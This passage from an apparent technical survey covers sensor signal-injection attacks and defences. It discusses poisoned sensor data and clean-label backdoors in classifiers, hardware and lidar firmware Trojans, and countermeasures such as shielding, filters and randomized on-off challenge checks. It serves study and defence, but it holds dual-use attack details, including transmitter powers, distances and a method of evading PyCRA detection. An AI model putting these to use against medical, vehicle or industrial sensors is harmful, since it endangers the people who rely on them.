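Their advice on telling an attack from drift, the natural change of data over time, works less well for injection. They consider slow change more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. If an attacker increased a perturbation slightly each day, the change would therefore look like sensor ageing.

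### Poisoned training data

A false reading can do harm long after the injection has stopped if someone trains a model on it. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, assume that operators retrain their models continuously or periodically on data from daily use, some of which comes from sensors. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, treat training data and live input as separate attack surfaces, but an injected signal can reach both because operators may later train on the live input. A detector that keeps learning from new readings can be corrupted in the same way.

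The simplest poisoning distorts the model's baseline for normal readings. If an attacker adds one standard deviation to a tenth of the readings, the average the model learns moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. A more ambitious attacker plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves correctly on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular trigger is present.

Many backdoor attacks depend on wrong labels. The attacker adds the trigger to examples of several classes and labels them all as the target class, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, and the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that belong to the target class.

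In a hypothetical case, a factory trains a model to recognise failing machines from their vibration. While a healthy machine is running, an attacker plays a tone that adds a faint, regular pattern to the accelerometer's readings. The accelerometer signs the altered readings, an engineer inspects the machine and correctly labels the recording "healthy", and the archive remains intact. If the model learns to associate the pattern with healthy machines, the attacker can later play the tone beside a failing machine and suppress the alarm.

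This attack may not work. The model can already recognize a healthy machine from its genuine vibration, so it can do well in training without using the pattern. The attacker must also be near the sensor twice and produce nearly the same perturbation both times, which is difficult when small changes in position or sampling rate alter it.

### Triggers that a sensor captured, and triggers added to files

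The clearest evidence on physically captured triggers comes from cameras. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers. The camera recorded the object in the scene, so no one had to edit it into the picture. However, the poisoned pictures carried the attacker's target label, so a reviewer who compared labels with pictures could have noticed the mismatch. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), which looks for suitable trigger objects in existing image collections, notes that physical triggers violate the assumptions of most backdoor defences and can evade leading ones.

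Clean-label experiments have tended to edit image files. *Narcissus* (2022) adds the trigger to training images in software and uses a physical version only once the model is in use. Because a camera loses some of the trigger's detail and sees it from different angles, the attack makes the trigger robust beforehand by placing and transforming it in many ways. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) combines correct labels with physical objects in tests on faces and animals, but it also plants the backdoor by making small computed changes to training images. If a camera had signed these images at capture, the signatures would no longer match after the edits.

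Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, attacked data from accelerometers and gyroscopes, which are closer to the factory case. Their software adds a small pattern to the readings before they reach an online service that recognises people's gait or activity. They call this a backdoor, although the attacker changes no training data. Authentication from the sensor chip to the service would stop the attack.

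None of these experiments combined an injected signal, a sensor that captured it and correct labels. The factory attack is therefore an inference from separate results, and its success rate is unknown.

### What dataset checks can find

Outlier removal misses small perturbations, just as a test on live readings does. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training readings are shifted by one standard deviation. Even a defender who knows every true value and accepts a 1% false alarm rate removes 58 of the shifted readings, along with 90 clean ones, so the poisoned share falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

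Some methods look for structure across the whole dataset instead. Activation clustering, for example, groups training examples by a network's internal response to them, in the hope that poisoned examples form their own cluster. Chathoth and Lee report that it did little against their attack, but their attack leaves the training data untouched, so this is weak evidence about how well the method works on poisoned datasets.

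Manual review is good at finding wrong labels and visible damage, such as stripes across a picture. It is much less useful when the label is right and the trigger is a ripple in an acceleration trace that people can't interpret by eye. The NSA and its partners similarly warn about edits that look valid to human reviewers but affect what a model learns.

Provenance records cannot show that a reading was false when the sensor took it, but they are useful once someone discovers this by other means. If an investigator learns that one accelerometer was under attack on a Tuesday afternoon, the owner can use the records to find every affected reading, delete those readings and retrain the model. A developer can also use the records to compare devices and limit how much of a dataset comes from any one of them. Most injection attacks work only over short distances, so if the data comes from hundreds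 of sites, an attacker would have to visit many of them to poison a substantial share.

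## Shielding, filtering and circuit design

Signatures protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. To keep the thermometer from reporting a false 22°C, an engineer has to weaken the injected signal before the ADC samples it. Engineers have long used the same tools against accidental interference, which enters a circuit by the same routes as an attack.

Engineers measure the weakening, or attenuation, in decibels (dB). If a signal has power P₁ before a filter and P₂ after it, the attenuation is

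10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂) dB.

Each 10 dB of attenuation divides the power by ten. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so dividing the voltage by ten takes 20 dB. Attenuations add up, so a 20 dB shield followed by a 30 dB filter gives 50 dB. To restore the original effect, an attacker has to multiply the transmitted power by the same factor, which is 100,000 for 50 dB.

In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) made an early systematic test of these tools against deliberate injection. They first showed that a radio transmitter of less than 100 milliwatts could put false sound into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from up to 1 or 2 metres away. They then measured how much several standard defences weakened the signal.

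### Enclosures and damping

A radio wave drives currents in a metal enclosure, and these currents largely cancel the wave inside. Foo Kune and colleagues coated the outside of a webcam with a conducting layer but left large holes for the lens, the microphone, two buttons and the stand. Even so, the false sound they recovered fell by more than 40 dB. They calculate that an attacker would need 10,000 times as much transmitter power to compensate, for example one kilowatt instead of 100 milliwatts.

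The conversion may overstate the power an attacker needs, because it assumes that the false sound grows in proportion to the radio wave's amplitude. If the webcam followed the square law described earlier, a 40 dB drop in the sound would mean a drop of only 20 dB in the wave, which 100 times the power would offset.

The human body also shields implanted devices. With a 10-watt amplifier, Foo Kune and colleagues stopped three defibrillators and a pacemaker from pacing at median distances of 0.7 to 1.6 metres in open air. When they submerged the devices and their leads in salt water, which imitates body tissue, they could not stop the pacing. With only the tips of the leads in the water, they had to come within about 5 centimetres to stop it. They concluded that the attack was not an urgent risk to public health.

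Blocking light and sound requires other barriers. An opaque cover can keep a laser off a microphone's diaphragm while letting sound travel around the cover, and foam can absorb sound before it shakes a gyroscope. But foam takes up space and traps heat, which is a problem for equipment that has to stay cool. An enclosure must leave an opening for a sensor that needs light or air from outside, and an attacker may be able to use that opening.

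Cables can carry interference past a shield, and longer wires pick up more of it. In a *SenTrojan* test, radio waves could raise a temperature sensor's reading by up to 5.6°C with 1-centimetre wires and by up to 27.1°C with 10-centimetre wires. Shortening the wires is therefore a cheap defence where the layout allows it.

### Filters before the first nonlinear part

A filter has to remove the attacker's carrier before a nonlinear component turns it into an ordinary-looking signal. That component may come earlier in the circuit than a designer expects since, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain, the protective diodes at an ADC's input and the voltage-comparing amplifiers inside it can both do this. A dependable filter therefore sits ahead of both the amplifier and the ADC, with little wire after it to pick up the carrier again.

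The accelerometer from the earlier example samples 1,000 times a second and mistakes a 5,003 Hz tone for a 3 Hz vibration. A simple filter made of one resistor and one capacitor, with a cut-off of 500 Hz, reduces the tone's amplitude to about a tenth (20 dB of attenuation). Adding a second such stage, isolated so that neither loads the other, reduces it to about a hundredth (40 dB). However, the two stages together also halve the amplitude of genuine vibrations at 500 Hz. A lower cut-off would weaken the tone further but also remove more of the real signal. Sampling at irregular times can also disrupt aliasing.

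Foo Kune and colleagues built a low-pass filter that let audio through and weakened their radio carrier by more than 40 dB. They measured the carrier itself, so this means the filter cut the carrier's power by a factor of more than 10,000.

Filters do much less against an attacker who can transmit at the frequencies the sensor needs. Foo Kune and colleagues took a pacemaker apart and found that its first filter weakened signals above 800 MHz by 40 dB but those below 5 MHz by only 4 dB. They therefore attacked heart devices with low-frequency signals in the range of a heartbeat. The filter did not prevent the attacks, but it led the researchers to use frequencies that short wires pick up poorly, which is one reason these attacks took about 10 watts when the microphone attacks took less than a tenth of a watt.

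### More linear amplifiers and narrower transducers

A perfectly linear amplifier would leave a modulated carrier at its own frequency, where a later filter could remove it. Real amplifiers can only approach perfect linearity. Halving the nonlinearity (k₂ in the earlier formula) halves the false voice, but the attacker can restore it by doubling the transmitted power. The false voice scales with the square of the carrier's amplitude, so shielding usually reduces it more than a modest improvement in linearity does.

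An amplifier also needs enough range to avoid clipping one side of a wave more than the other, because no later filter can remove the resulting shift in the average.

Designers can use transducers that respond to fewer kinds of signal. Xiao and colleagues cite proposals for microphones that are insensitive to ultrasound, which would stop many inaudible commands at the first step. They also note that designers often choose a transducer without considering the other forms of energy it responds to, such as light falling on a microphone's thin diaphragm. Datasheets rarely mention these responses. Reducing sensitivity has limits for gyroscopes, because they measure rotation through the vibration of a resonating structure and must stay sensitive to its resonant frequency.

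### Balanced inputs

A balanced, or differential, input measures the voltage between two wires instead of between one wire and ground. Interference tends to reach both wires alike, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Suppose the first wire carries the genuine signal s plus interference c, and the second picks up slightly less interference, (1 − ε)c. The result is

(s + c) − (1 − ε)c = s + εc.

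If the wires match perfectly, ε is zero and the interference disappears. A mismatch of about 3% leaves 3% of the interference, an attenuation of 30 dB.

Foo Kune and colleagues measured this attenuation for a pacemaker lead with two conductors instead of one. The conductors cannot match perfectly because the inner one sticks out 2.4 centimetres beyond the outer one at the heart end, and the outer one is a centimetre longer at the other end. The heart devices in the open-air attacks already had two-conductor leads, so 30 dB of attenuation was not enough to protect them.

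| Measure tested by Foo Kune and colleagues | Attenuation | Extra transmitter power needed | Reduction in range at the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conducting coat on a webcam, with large holes | Over 40 dB | 10,000 times (100 under the square law) | 100 times (10 under the square law) |
| Low-pass filter against a radio carrier | Over 40 dB | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| Two-conductor pacemaker lead | 30 dB | 1,000 times | About 32 times |

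The last column assumes that power falls with the square of the distance, an assumption that is unreliable very close to an antenna. Each figure comes from one piece of hardware. Foo Kune and colleagues did not test the three measures together, and their attenuations would add up only if the signal could not bypass any of them.

### Cleaner power supplies

Interference on a power cable reaches the sensor as small changes in its supply voltage. A voltage regulator smooths these out, and a well-designed amplifier passes on little of what remains. The power supply rejection ratio, expressed in decibels, measures how well a circuit resists these changes. According to Xiao and colleagues, Wang's team improved this ratio by changing the regulator's design.

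A regulator responds to the voltage between the supply wire and the ground wire. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang and colleagues bypassed the regulator by injecting their signal into the ground wire. The supply and ground then rise and fall together, so the regulator has no difference to correct. The ground wire acts as an antenna inside the device and induces a signal in the measuring wire beside it. A balanced circuit would cancel this signal only if its two lines had exactly the same impedance (resistance to alternating current) and the same stray connections to their surroundings. Component tolerances, board layout and manufacturing variation all upset that match.

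The attack reached cameras and microphones up to 15 metres away, even though many of these devices presumably had regulators and filters. A metal case around the whole device might not help, because the ground wire passes through it. A shield would have to separate the ground wire from the measuring wire inside the device. Jiang and colleagues identify the lack of such shielding and the circuit's asymmetry as the two root causes.

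### Cancelling what gets through

Foo Kune and colleagues also tried to subtract interference that had already entered the device. Their method uses a second conductor, such as an implant's communication antenna, that picks up the attacker's radio signal but not the heartbeat. The device first divides the signal strength on this antenna by its usual level in quiet surroundings. In open air, pacing stopped when this ratio reached about 2.1, so the device can start the cancellation when the ratio is near that value.

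The antenna and the heart lead receive the same attack in different shapes, so the device has to learn how one relates to the other. If v[n] is the latest sample from the antenna and y[n] the latest from the lead, the cleaned signal is

y[n] − (h₀v[n] + h₁v[n−1] + h₂v[n−2] + …).

The part in brackets is an estimate of the perturbation. After each sample, the program adjusts the weights h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on to reduce the remaining interference.

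Foo Kune and colleagues tested this method on one of their most effective attack waveforms. The error was large when the attack began, then fell quickly until the original heartbeat was visible again. It was greatest after large changes in amplitude, so an adaptive attacker might keep it high by constantly varying the signal, but they did not test this. The method also assumes that the antenna and lead respond linearly, so it is better suited to slow signals picked up directly than to a voice that a nonlinear amplifier has extracted from a carrier. Dummy sensors provide a similar reference, which is used to detect an attack rather than subtracted from the measurement.

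Another proposed check tests whether a beat sensed by a pacemaker is genuine. The pacemaker responds to each suspicious beat with a small pulse. Heart muscle cannot contract again for a short time after a beat, so if the beat was real, no new peak should appear for about 200 milliseconds. If one does appear, either the first beat was false or interference is still arriving, and the device should stop relying on the lead. It could then pace at a fixed rate.

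A false beat passes this check if it falls just after a real one. With a 200-millisecond recovery period and one beat a second, the chance of this is 20%. The chance that three independent false beats would all pass is 0.8%, but regularly spaced false beats are not independent, so the real chance is higher. Foo Kune and colleagues tested the check only in a computer model of the heart and said it needed medical study.

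### Why compatibility tests are not enough

Most electronic products must pass electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) tests before sale. These tests check that a device does not disturb other equipment and keeps working amid ordinary interference. They encourage shielding and filtering, which makes some attacks harder. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that the tests cover only specific frequency ranges, while an attacker can search for the frequency a particular circuit picks up best.

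An attacker can also choose the waveform. According to Foo Kune and colleagues, work on electromagnetic compatibility treats interference as benign, either as random noise or as a disturbance in a narrow band. They transmitted an imitation heartbeat at a hospital heart monitor connected to a patient simulator. The simulator was producing ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is fatal without treatment, but the monitor reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. They had made the attack easier by leaving two leads disconnected within 5 centimetres of the antenna. The monitor kept working throughout, so it could have passed a test for breakdowns alone.

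The standard for heart implants accounts for part of the problem by separating the frequencies at which phones and shop security gates may transmit from the much lower ones at which an implant senses the heart. In the lower range, even weak emissions are more likely to interfere, and the implant cannot filter them heavily without losing the heartbeat. This works as long as other people's equipment stays out of that range, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

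Testing a sensor on its own can also miss weaknesses that appear after assembly. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors mounted at certain places on a motherboard gave wrong readings because the board resonated. Ordinary sensor tests check accuracy with the kind of signal the sensor is built to measure.

Testing every possible signal would be impractical, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that designers work out which kinds of energy a transducer can convert, simulate how its parts interact, and concentrate on the responses strong enough to exploit. The wires inside a tiny mechanical sensor, for example, are so short that they would probably respond only to waves near the infrared, so conventional radio tests of them would reveal little. If a manufacturer cannot redesign an older sensor, its datasheet should at least list the known weaknesses.

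### Costs and ratings

Xiao and colleagues rate defences by the attacks they apply to and the burden they impose. The table gives their ratings for hardware measures, with redundant sensors for comparison. "Effect on use" means the impact on users or on what the system can do.

| Measure | Attacks it applies to | Cost | Effect on use | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower transducer response | Sound, laser, radiated EMI | Low | Low | Medium |
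| Stronger filtering | All | Medium | Medium | High |
| More linear amplifier | All | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Anti-aliasing at the ADC | All | Low | Low | Low |
| Better-balanced input | Radiated and conducted EMI | Medium | Low | High |
| Better supply rejection | Radiated and conducted EMI | Low | Low | Medium |
| Isolation of communication lines | Radiated and conducted EMI | High | Medium | High |
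| Shielding | All | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Redundant sensors | Sound, laser, radiated EMI | High | High | High |

All of these ratings, including the three-level ratings of effectiveness, are judgements. Xiao and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative, and they did not build the defences or test them against a common set of attacks. Foo Kune's decibel figures are measurements, but of very few devices.

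The ratings are rough, as the two filtering rows show. Anti-aliasing usually means putting a filter before the ADC, yet it is rated low on every burden, while stronger filtering is rated medium or high. "Applies to all attacks" is also broad. Shielding can work against sound, light and EMI, but each needs a different material, and a shield against interference from the ground wire has to go in a different place.

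The ratings also leave out a trade-off in sensitivity. A more sensitive sensor can detect fainter signals and may let a battery-powered device use less energy, but it also responds to weaker injected signals. Xiao and colleagues consider the balance between usefulness and resistance to attack an open problem.

### Hardware altered before delivery

Hardware defenses depend on the parts in the sensor, so someone who controls those parts can undo the defenses. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit change that stays inactive until triggered. *SenTrojan* assumes an attacker who can alter a sensor's analog circuit during design, manufacture, assembly or maintenance, using only small, common components.

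Some of these Trojans add a circuit that takes over the sensor's output when it detects a chosen signal. The false reading can persist after the signal stops, until someone resets the sensor. Other Trojans degrade an existing part, for example by raising a filter's cut-off or reducing an amplifier's range. In one test, a sound shifted the reading of an altered tilt sensor by 159 degrees but did not disturb a normal one. In another, ultrasound produced a recognisable command in a microphone with a single extra component, but only noise in a normal microphone.

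Without the trigger, the altered sensors' readings were more than 97% similar to those of normal ones. Noise, drift and response time changed by less than 5%. Power consumption changed by as much as 16.5% in one sensor, but it also varies a lot in normal use, so a buyer might not notice. It is less clear whether a visual inspection would find the Trojans, because most of the prototypes were on separate circuit boards. One was built into a microphone module, where it took up about 6 by 2 millimetres.

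Of the defences that *SenTrojan* discusses, only shielding has reported test results. It can help because the trigger still has to arrive from outside, as sound, light or radio waves. The case for the other defences rests on argument:

- Electromagnetic emissions might reveal an added circuit, but probably not a slightly altered part.
- Functional tests with unusual signals could set off a Trojan, unless it waits for a longer signal than the test provides.
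- Impedance measurements could expose a change if the buyer has a trustworthy sensor for comparison.
- Checks during use could look for unusual frequencies or for disagreement with other sensors.

A Trojan can also be in software. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, assume that an attacker has already put malware into a lidar's firmware, the software that runs inside the sensor. The manufacturer, Ouster, helped them make the altered firmware for a closed test, so the study does not show a weakness in Ouster's commercial products. The malware stayed inactive until a hand-held device sent it a pattern of light pulses. The trigger worked from about 90 metres away, when the light reflected off walls, and on a lidar passing at 56 kilometres an hour.

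The malware could then shut the lidar down, add false people to its point cloud or delete real objects. In single demonstrations on an autonomous vehicle, these effects caused an emergency stop, an abandoned mission and a collision with a traffic barrel. The pulses only need to activate the malware, which creates any false points itself, so a detector that looks for spoofed echoes may miss the attack.

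Two of Hallyburton and Pajic's results are relevant to defences, although they did not set out to test specific ones. Combining the vehicle's lidar with cameras that worked normally prevented none of the three outcomes. They also checked whether false people had an unnatural density of points. In the scene they examined, the density was within 5% of that of real pedestrians, and malware that writes the points itself could adjust the density further.

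An optical filter is unlikely to solve the problem, because the trigger uses light that the lidar has to receive to work. Hallyburton and Pajic instead recommend protecting the firmware with secure boot, which lets the sensor run only software with a valid signature, and runtime attestation, which makes it repeatedly prove to another computer that it is still running approved code. Neither helps if a supplier adds the malware before the manufacturer signs the firmware, because the malicious code is then part of the approved version. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore also recommend vetting suppliers and having independent experts audit the firmware.

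## Secret on-off switching and irregular sampling

Shields and filters make a perturbation smaller, but they do not tell the defender whether one is present. If the defender can force the true value s to zero for a moment, however, the earlier equation y = s + n + a shrinks to noise plus perturbation,

y = n + a,

and anything above the usual noise is false. An attacker who knew when this moment was coming would simply stop transmitting, so the defender has to choose it at random.

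Computer security has a similar technique called challenge and response, in which one party sets a task that only the genuine other party can perform, such as a calculation with a secret key. Here the challenge is that the sensor suddenly stops transmitting, and the correct response is that no signal comes back. Switching a signal off is the simplest version of this approach. Lidars that vary their pulses at random and controllers that hide a secret pattern in their commands use related ideas.

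### Silencing an active sensor

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a method first published in 2015. Its main example is the wheel-speed sensor in a car's anti-lock brakes. A coil produces a magnetic field beside a toothed metal ring that turns with the wheel. The passing teeth disturb the field, and a second coil picks up a wave whose frequency gives the speed. In a simulation, a falsely low speed reading from one rear wheel made a car skid off an icy road while braking.

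The ring produces no field of its own, so if the first coil goes quiet, the genuine signal has to die away. PyCRA multiplies the coil's normal output A(t) by a switch u(t) that is either 1 or 0:

B(t) = u(t) A(t).

The processor sets u to 0 for a few milliseconds at a random moment. An attacker who keeps transmitting is detected immediately. A more careful attacker watches the coil's field and stops transmitting when the field disappears. But no transmitter can stop instantly, so some of the false signal remains for a short time τ, the attacker's delay.

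The sensor has a delay too, and it may be the longer of the two. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to vanish and the sensor's own took about 30. The processor therefore cannot wait for complete silence. Instead, it uses a model of the sensor's circuit to predict how the genuine signal should fade, and subtracts this prediction from the reading. If z₁ to z_T are the differences, or residuals, over T samples, the suspicion score is

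g = (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_T²) / T,

and an alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a chi-squared detector, after the distribution that the squares of normally distributed noise follow. Suppose the model is usually wrong by about 0.005 volts, roughly the error that Shoukry and colleagues measured, so that g is normally about 0.000025. An attacker's fading signal that leaves residuals of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 volts raises g to about 0.0019, some 75 times as much.

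Shoukry and colleagues built a sensor around a toothed ring from a Mazda and used another coil as the attacker. The ring produced a 71 Hz wave, while the attacker's wave rose from 60 Hz to just over 400 Hz. Over more than 30 experiments, detection depended mainly on the attacker's delay. At 10,000 samples a second, the detector reliably told attacked signals from clean ones if the delay was at least 500 to 700 microseconds. At 30,000 samples a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. An attacker who also tried to cancel the genuine wave did about equally badly, because detection still depended on how quickly the attacking coil could stop. Shoukry and colleagues surveyed commercial coils and concluded that any coil strong enough for the attack would need much longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

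The detector's accuracy depends on how well its model matches the circuit, which changes with temperature and age. Raising the threshold avoids false alarms but makes attacks easier to hide. PyCRA can partly compensate by measuring the model's ordinary error after installation and setting the threshold accordingly.

The method can also reveal an eavesdropper beside a radio-frequency identification (RFID) reader, such as one that reads door cards. The eavesdropper's antenna takes a little energy from the reader's field, which changes how the field responds to switching. In over an hour of recordings, PyCRA detected every eavesdropper close enough to read the card.

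### Recovering the true speed

After an alarm, the brakes still need the wheel's speed, which the 2016 version of PyCRA tries to recover from the attacked signal. A wheel at steady speed produces a wave at one frequency. If the attacker adds another, the signal may have peaks at 50 Hz and 120 Hz, either of which could be real. During the silence, the genuine 50 Hz peak fades as the model predicts, but the attacker's 120 Hz peak stays up slightly longer. The processor averages the squared difference between the actual and predicted strength at each frequency, and marks a frequency as false if the average passes a threshold. It then calculates the speed from the remaining peak.

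More than 90 experiments showed that recovering the true speed requires a much slower attacker than detection does. A delay of 10 to 15 milliseconds was enough in most cases, over ten times what detection required. An attacker who could stop within 1 millisecond would set off the alarm but might still hide the true speed. When the attacker also tried to cancel the genuine wave, that wave reappeared briefly each time the coil came back on, because the cancelling signal took time to resume. The method assumes that the false signal sits at a few distinct frequencies, so it would not help against jamming spread over the whole frequency range.

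Shoukry and colleagues also propose a "confusion phase" to delay the attacker further. After the silence, the coil turns back on at a fraction 1/β of its normal strength and rises to full strength at another random moment. The attacker has to decide from a weak, noisy signal whether the silence is over. Resuming too early exposes the attack, while waiting gives the sensor some clean readings.

According to their analysis, reducing the coil's strength by a factor of β multiplies the attacker's delay by β², so half strength gives four times the delay. Premature restarts also add up. If the attacker makes this mistake with probability α at each challenge, the chance of exposure after K challenges is at least

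1 − (1 − α)^K.

If the attacker has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each challenge, 100 challenges expose the attacker at least 63% of the time. The weaker field also makes the genuine signal harder to measure, so the sensor needs much of the extra time to get an equally good estimate.

### An attacker who stops in time

A digital detector receives the signal only when the ADC takes a sample. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, used this to bypass PyCRA. If the attacker notices that the sensor has stopped transmitting and stops before the next sample, the data contain nothing false. The attack therefore goes undetected whenever the attacker's reaction delay τ is shorter than the time between samples.

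Shin and colleagues tested this on a medical drop counter, which uses an infrared beam to count falling drops of medicine. They added PyCRA's check to the counter and defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. In *Sampling Race*, the attacker's delay was as short as 2.8 microseconds, which is less than the 5 microseconds between samples for a sensor that samples 200,000 times a second, the rate Shoukry and colleagues gave for high-end microcontrollers.

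To be sure of at least one sample before the false signal disappears, the defender would need a rate above

1 / 0.0000028 ≈ 357,000 samples a second.

This is probably too low in practice, since one sample may not stand out from the noise. In the wheel-sensor tests, the detector worked well when the false signal lasted about three to seven sampling periods. At the same ratio, the drop counter would need roughly 1.1 to 2.5 million samples a second. Converters that fast are easy to buy, but a quicker attacker would raise the requirement again. The method is more convincing for magnetic sensors than for optical ones, because a coil has to release the energy in its field before it stops emitting, while an infrared light source can switch off in well under a microsecond.

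The confusion phase does not prevent this attack, because it makes only the end of the silence hard to notice. The silence begins with a drop from full strength, which is easy to see. *Sampling Race* suggests using several kinds of sensor, or enclosing the emitter, receiver and measured object so tightly that no outside signal can reach them. An enclosure may suit a drop counter, but not a radar or parking sensor, which has to sense objects in the open.

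### Switching a passive sensor with secret bits

PyCRA works by silencing a sensor's emitter, so it can't protect a microphone or thermometer, which has none. For such sensors, Youqian Zhang and Kasper Rasmussen proposed in 2020 switching the sensor's own power off and on. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Zhang, 2022) describes the scheme, which protects against EMI that enters through the wire between a sensor and its ADC. When the sensor has no power, its output should settle at a known level, usually 0 volts. The wire can still pick up radio waves, so any other value suggests an attack.

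For each reading, the microcontroller draws n secret random bits and turns each into a pair of samples. A 1 means the sensor is off for the first sample and on for the second, and a 0 means the reverse. This encoding is called Manchester coding. A reading therefore takes 2n samples, half with the sensor on and half with it off. The microcontroller accepts the reading only if every "off" sample is zero and all the "on" samples agree.

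Suppose the room thermometer produces 0.19 volts at 19°C and an attacker wants it to report 22°C. With n = 8, the attacker has to add 0.03 volts to all eight "on" samples without touching any of the eight "off" samples. Even an attacker who knows exactly when each pair begins has to guess the order within it. One wrong guess leaves an "off" sample at 0.03 volts and an "on" sample at 0.19 while the others are at 0.22, so it fails both checks. The chance of guessing all eight pairs correctly is

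(1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%.

The price is 16 samples for one reading. A converter that takes 1,000 samples a second can now deliver only 62.5 readings a second:

| Secret bits (n) | Samples per reading | Readings a second | Chance of guessing one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 125 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 16 | 62.5 | 0.39% |
| 16 | 32 | 31.25 | 0.0015% |
| 128 | 256 | 3.9 | About 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |

Better accuracy offsets some of the overhead, because the microcontroller can average the eight "on" samples, which reduces independent noise by a factor of about 2.8. Zhang suggests a large n such as 128 but argues that 8 can be enough. An attacker who tries 256 times should expect 255 alarms and one success, and after so many alarms the microcontroller can reject the successful reading too.

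### When the scheme works

The check for equal "on" samples assumes that the true value does not change during a reading. With n = 8 and 1,000 samples a second, a reading takes 16 milliseconds, and room temperature hardly changes in that time.

Sound changes over time, so a difference between samples no longer proves an attack. An attacker can then alter one "on" sample with a 50% chance of success, or k of them with a chance of 2^−k. Zhang argues that a few altered samples make only short spikes, which a filter can remove if the defender knows how fast the genuine signal can change. To insert a false word, the attacker would have to guess correctly many times. The ADC must also sample at a rate at least four times the highest frequency of interest, which is 80,000 samples a second for a microphone that responds up to 20,000 Hz.

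The sensor must also switch quickly and settle before the ADC samples it. Zhang's microphone took 2.45 microseconds to change state. To avoid using samples taken during the change, Zhang sampled it about 667,000 times a second and discarded the first and last sample of each "on" or "off" period. A gyroscope would be a poor candidate because its internal structure has to build up a steady vibration before it can measure.

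The defense should cut power only to the sensor. Zhang left the microphone's amplifier on because an unpowered amplifier would hide any signal injected upstream of it. Some sensors, such as thermocouples and photodiodes, have no power supply to switch off. For these, Zhang proposes placing a switch within a few millimetres of the sensor's output, so that nearly all of the vulnerable wire stays connected to the ADC during "off" samples.

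The comparison with PyCRA depends on how much the attacker can observe. Zhang argues that a faster attacker gains nothing, because the secret is the order of the samples and the attacker in the model already knows their timing. This holds only if the attacker cannot detect the switching as it happens. Unlike PyCRA's coil, a passive sensor does not broadcast its state, but every change in its supply current creates a faint field, and an attacker close enough to measure that field might be able to react.

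A more serious limit is that the scheme probably cannot detect false signals that enter at the transducer, such as ultrasound or a laser aimed at a microphone's diaphragm. If ultrasound shakes the diaphragm while the microphone has no power, the output stays at zero, just as it would for real speech, so every "off" sample passes. A constant false value created in the transducer would also shift all the "on" samples equally. The scheme should still detect a radio wave in the wiring.

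### Tests on a microphone and a thermometer

Zhang first showed that the attacks worked without the defence. A radio transmitter 10 centimetres from the microphone produced a 1,000 Hz tone that closely matched a real one from a loudspeaker, with a correlation above 0.93. Another transmission raised a thermometer's reading from about 25°C to 38°C.

With the defence in place, the microphone system detected the false signal in all 100 measurements without real sound and all 100 with it. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean measurements. The recovered sound had a correlation above 0.99 with an ordinary recording and about as little noise. The thermometer also detected all 100 attacks.

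These attackers transmitted continuously and did not try to guess the secret, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the check would perform against an adaptive attacker. The tests also reused the same four bits, whereas a real device would need new ones for each reading. To imitate an attacker who guesses, Zhang simulated a coin toss for each pair and spliced together thermometer data recorded with and without the attack. The check caught 93 of 100 such attacks, close to the 93.75% expected for n = 4. This supports the arithmetic, but the simulated attacker did not have to time a real transmission to fit the pairs.

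Noise also forces the detector to tolerate small deviations, so some attacks can go undetected no matter how many secret bits it uses. The thermometer accepted "off" samples of up to 0.015 volts and a similar spread among the "on" samples. An attacker whose signal changes every sample by less than this can transmit continuously without knowing the secret.

### Checking commands on their way to a motor

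An actuator turns an electrical signal into movement, sound or heat. Interference in its wires can change what it does, but the actuator has no processor to run a check. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (Zhang and Rasmussen, 2022) uses a method for this case that doesn't involve on-off switching. A microcontroller has access to the command it sent to a motor, whereas it has no independent information about the room temperature.

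The microcontroller sends two copies of the command, one along the wire to the actuator's driver circuit and the other along a reference wire. An amplifier subtracts one from the other, and a simple circuit raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The balanced inputs described earlier need two wires that are as similar as possible, so that interference cancels. Here the wires have to differ, for example in length or shielding, so that it does not. If the main wire picks up K times as much of the attacker's signal as the reference wire, the share that survives the subtraction is

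1 − 1/K.

When the wires are identical, K is 1 and the detector picks up none of the signal. It picks up half of the signal when K is 2 and 90% when K is 10.

Even when radio waves are too fast for the amplifier to follow, its transistors rectify them into a steady offset. This offset helps an attacker shift a thermometer's reading, but the detector can also measure it.

In a loudspeaker circuit, Zhang and Rasmussen detected all 240 signals they injected by cable and 389 of 400 they sent by radio from about 2 centimetres away. They judged the 11 missed signals too weak to affect the sound noticeably. In a motor circuit, they detected all 210 signals. The setup favoured the detector, because they put a loop in the main wire to make it a better antenna and kept the reference wire short. A compact product might have a much smaller K. The alarm does not block the false command, so the motor may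 already be moving when the microcontroller responds.

### Irregular sampling in accelerometers

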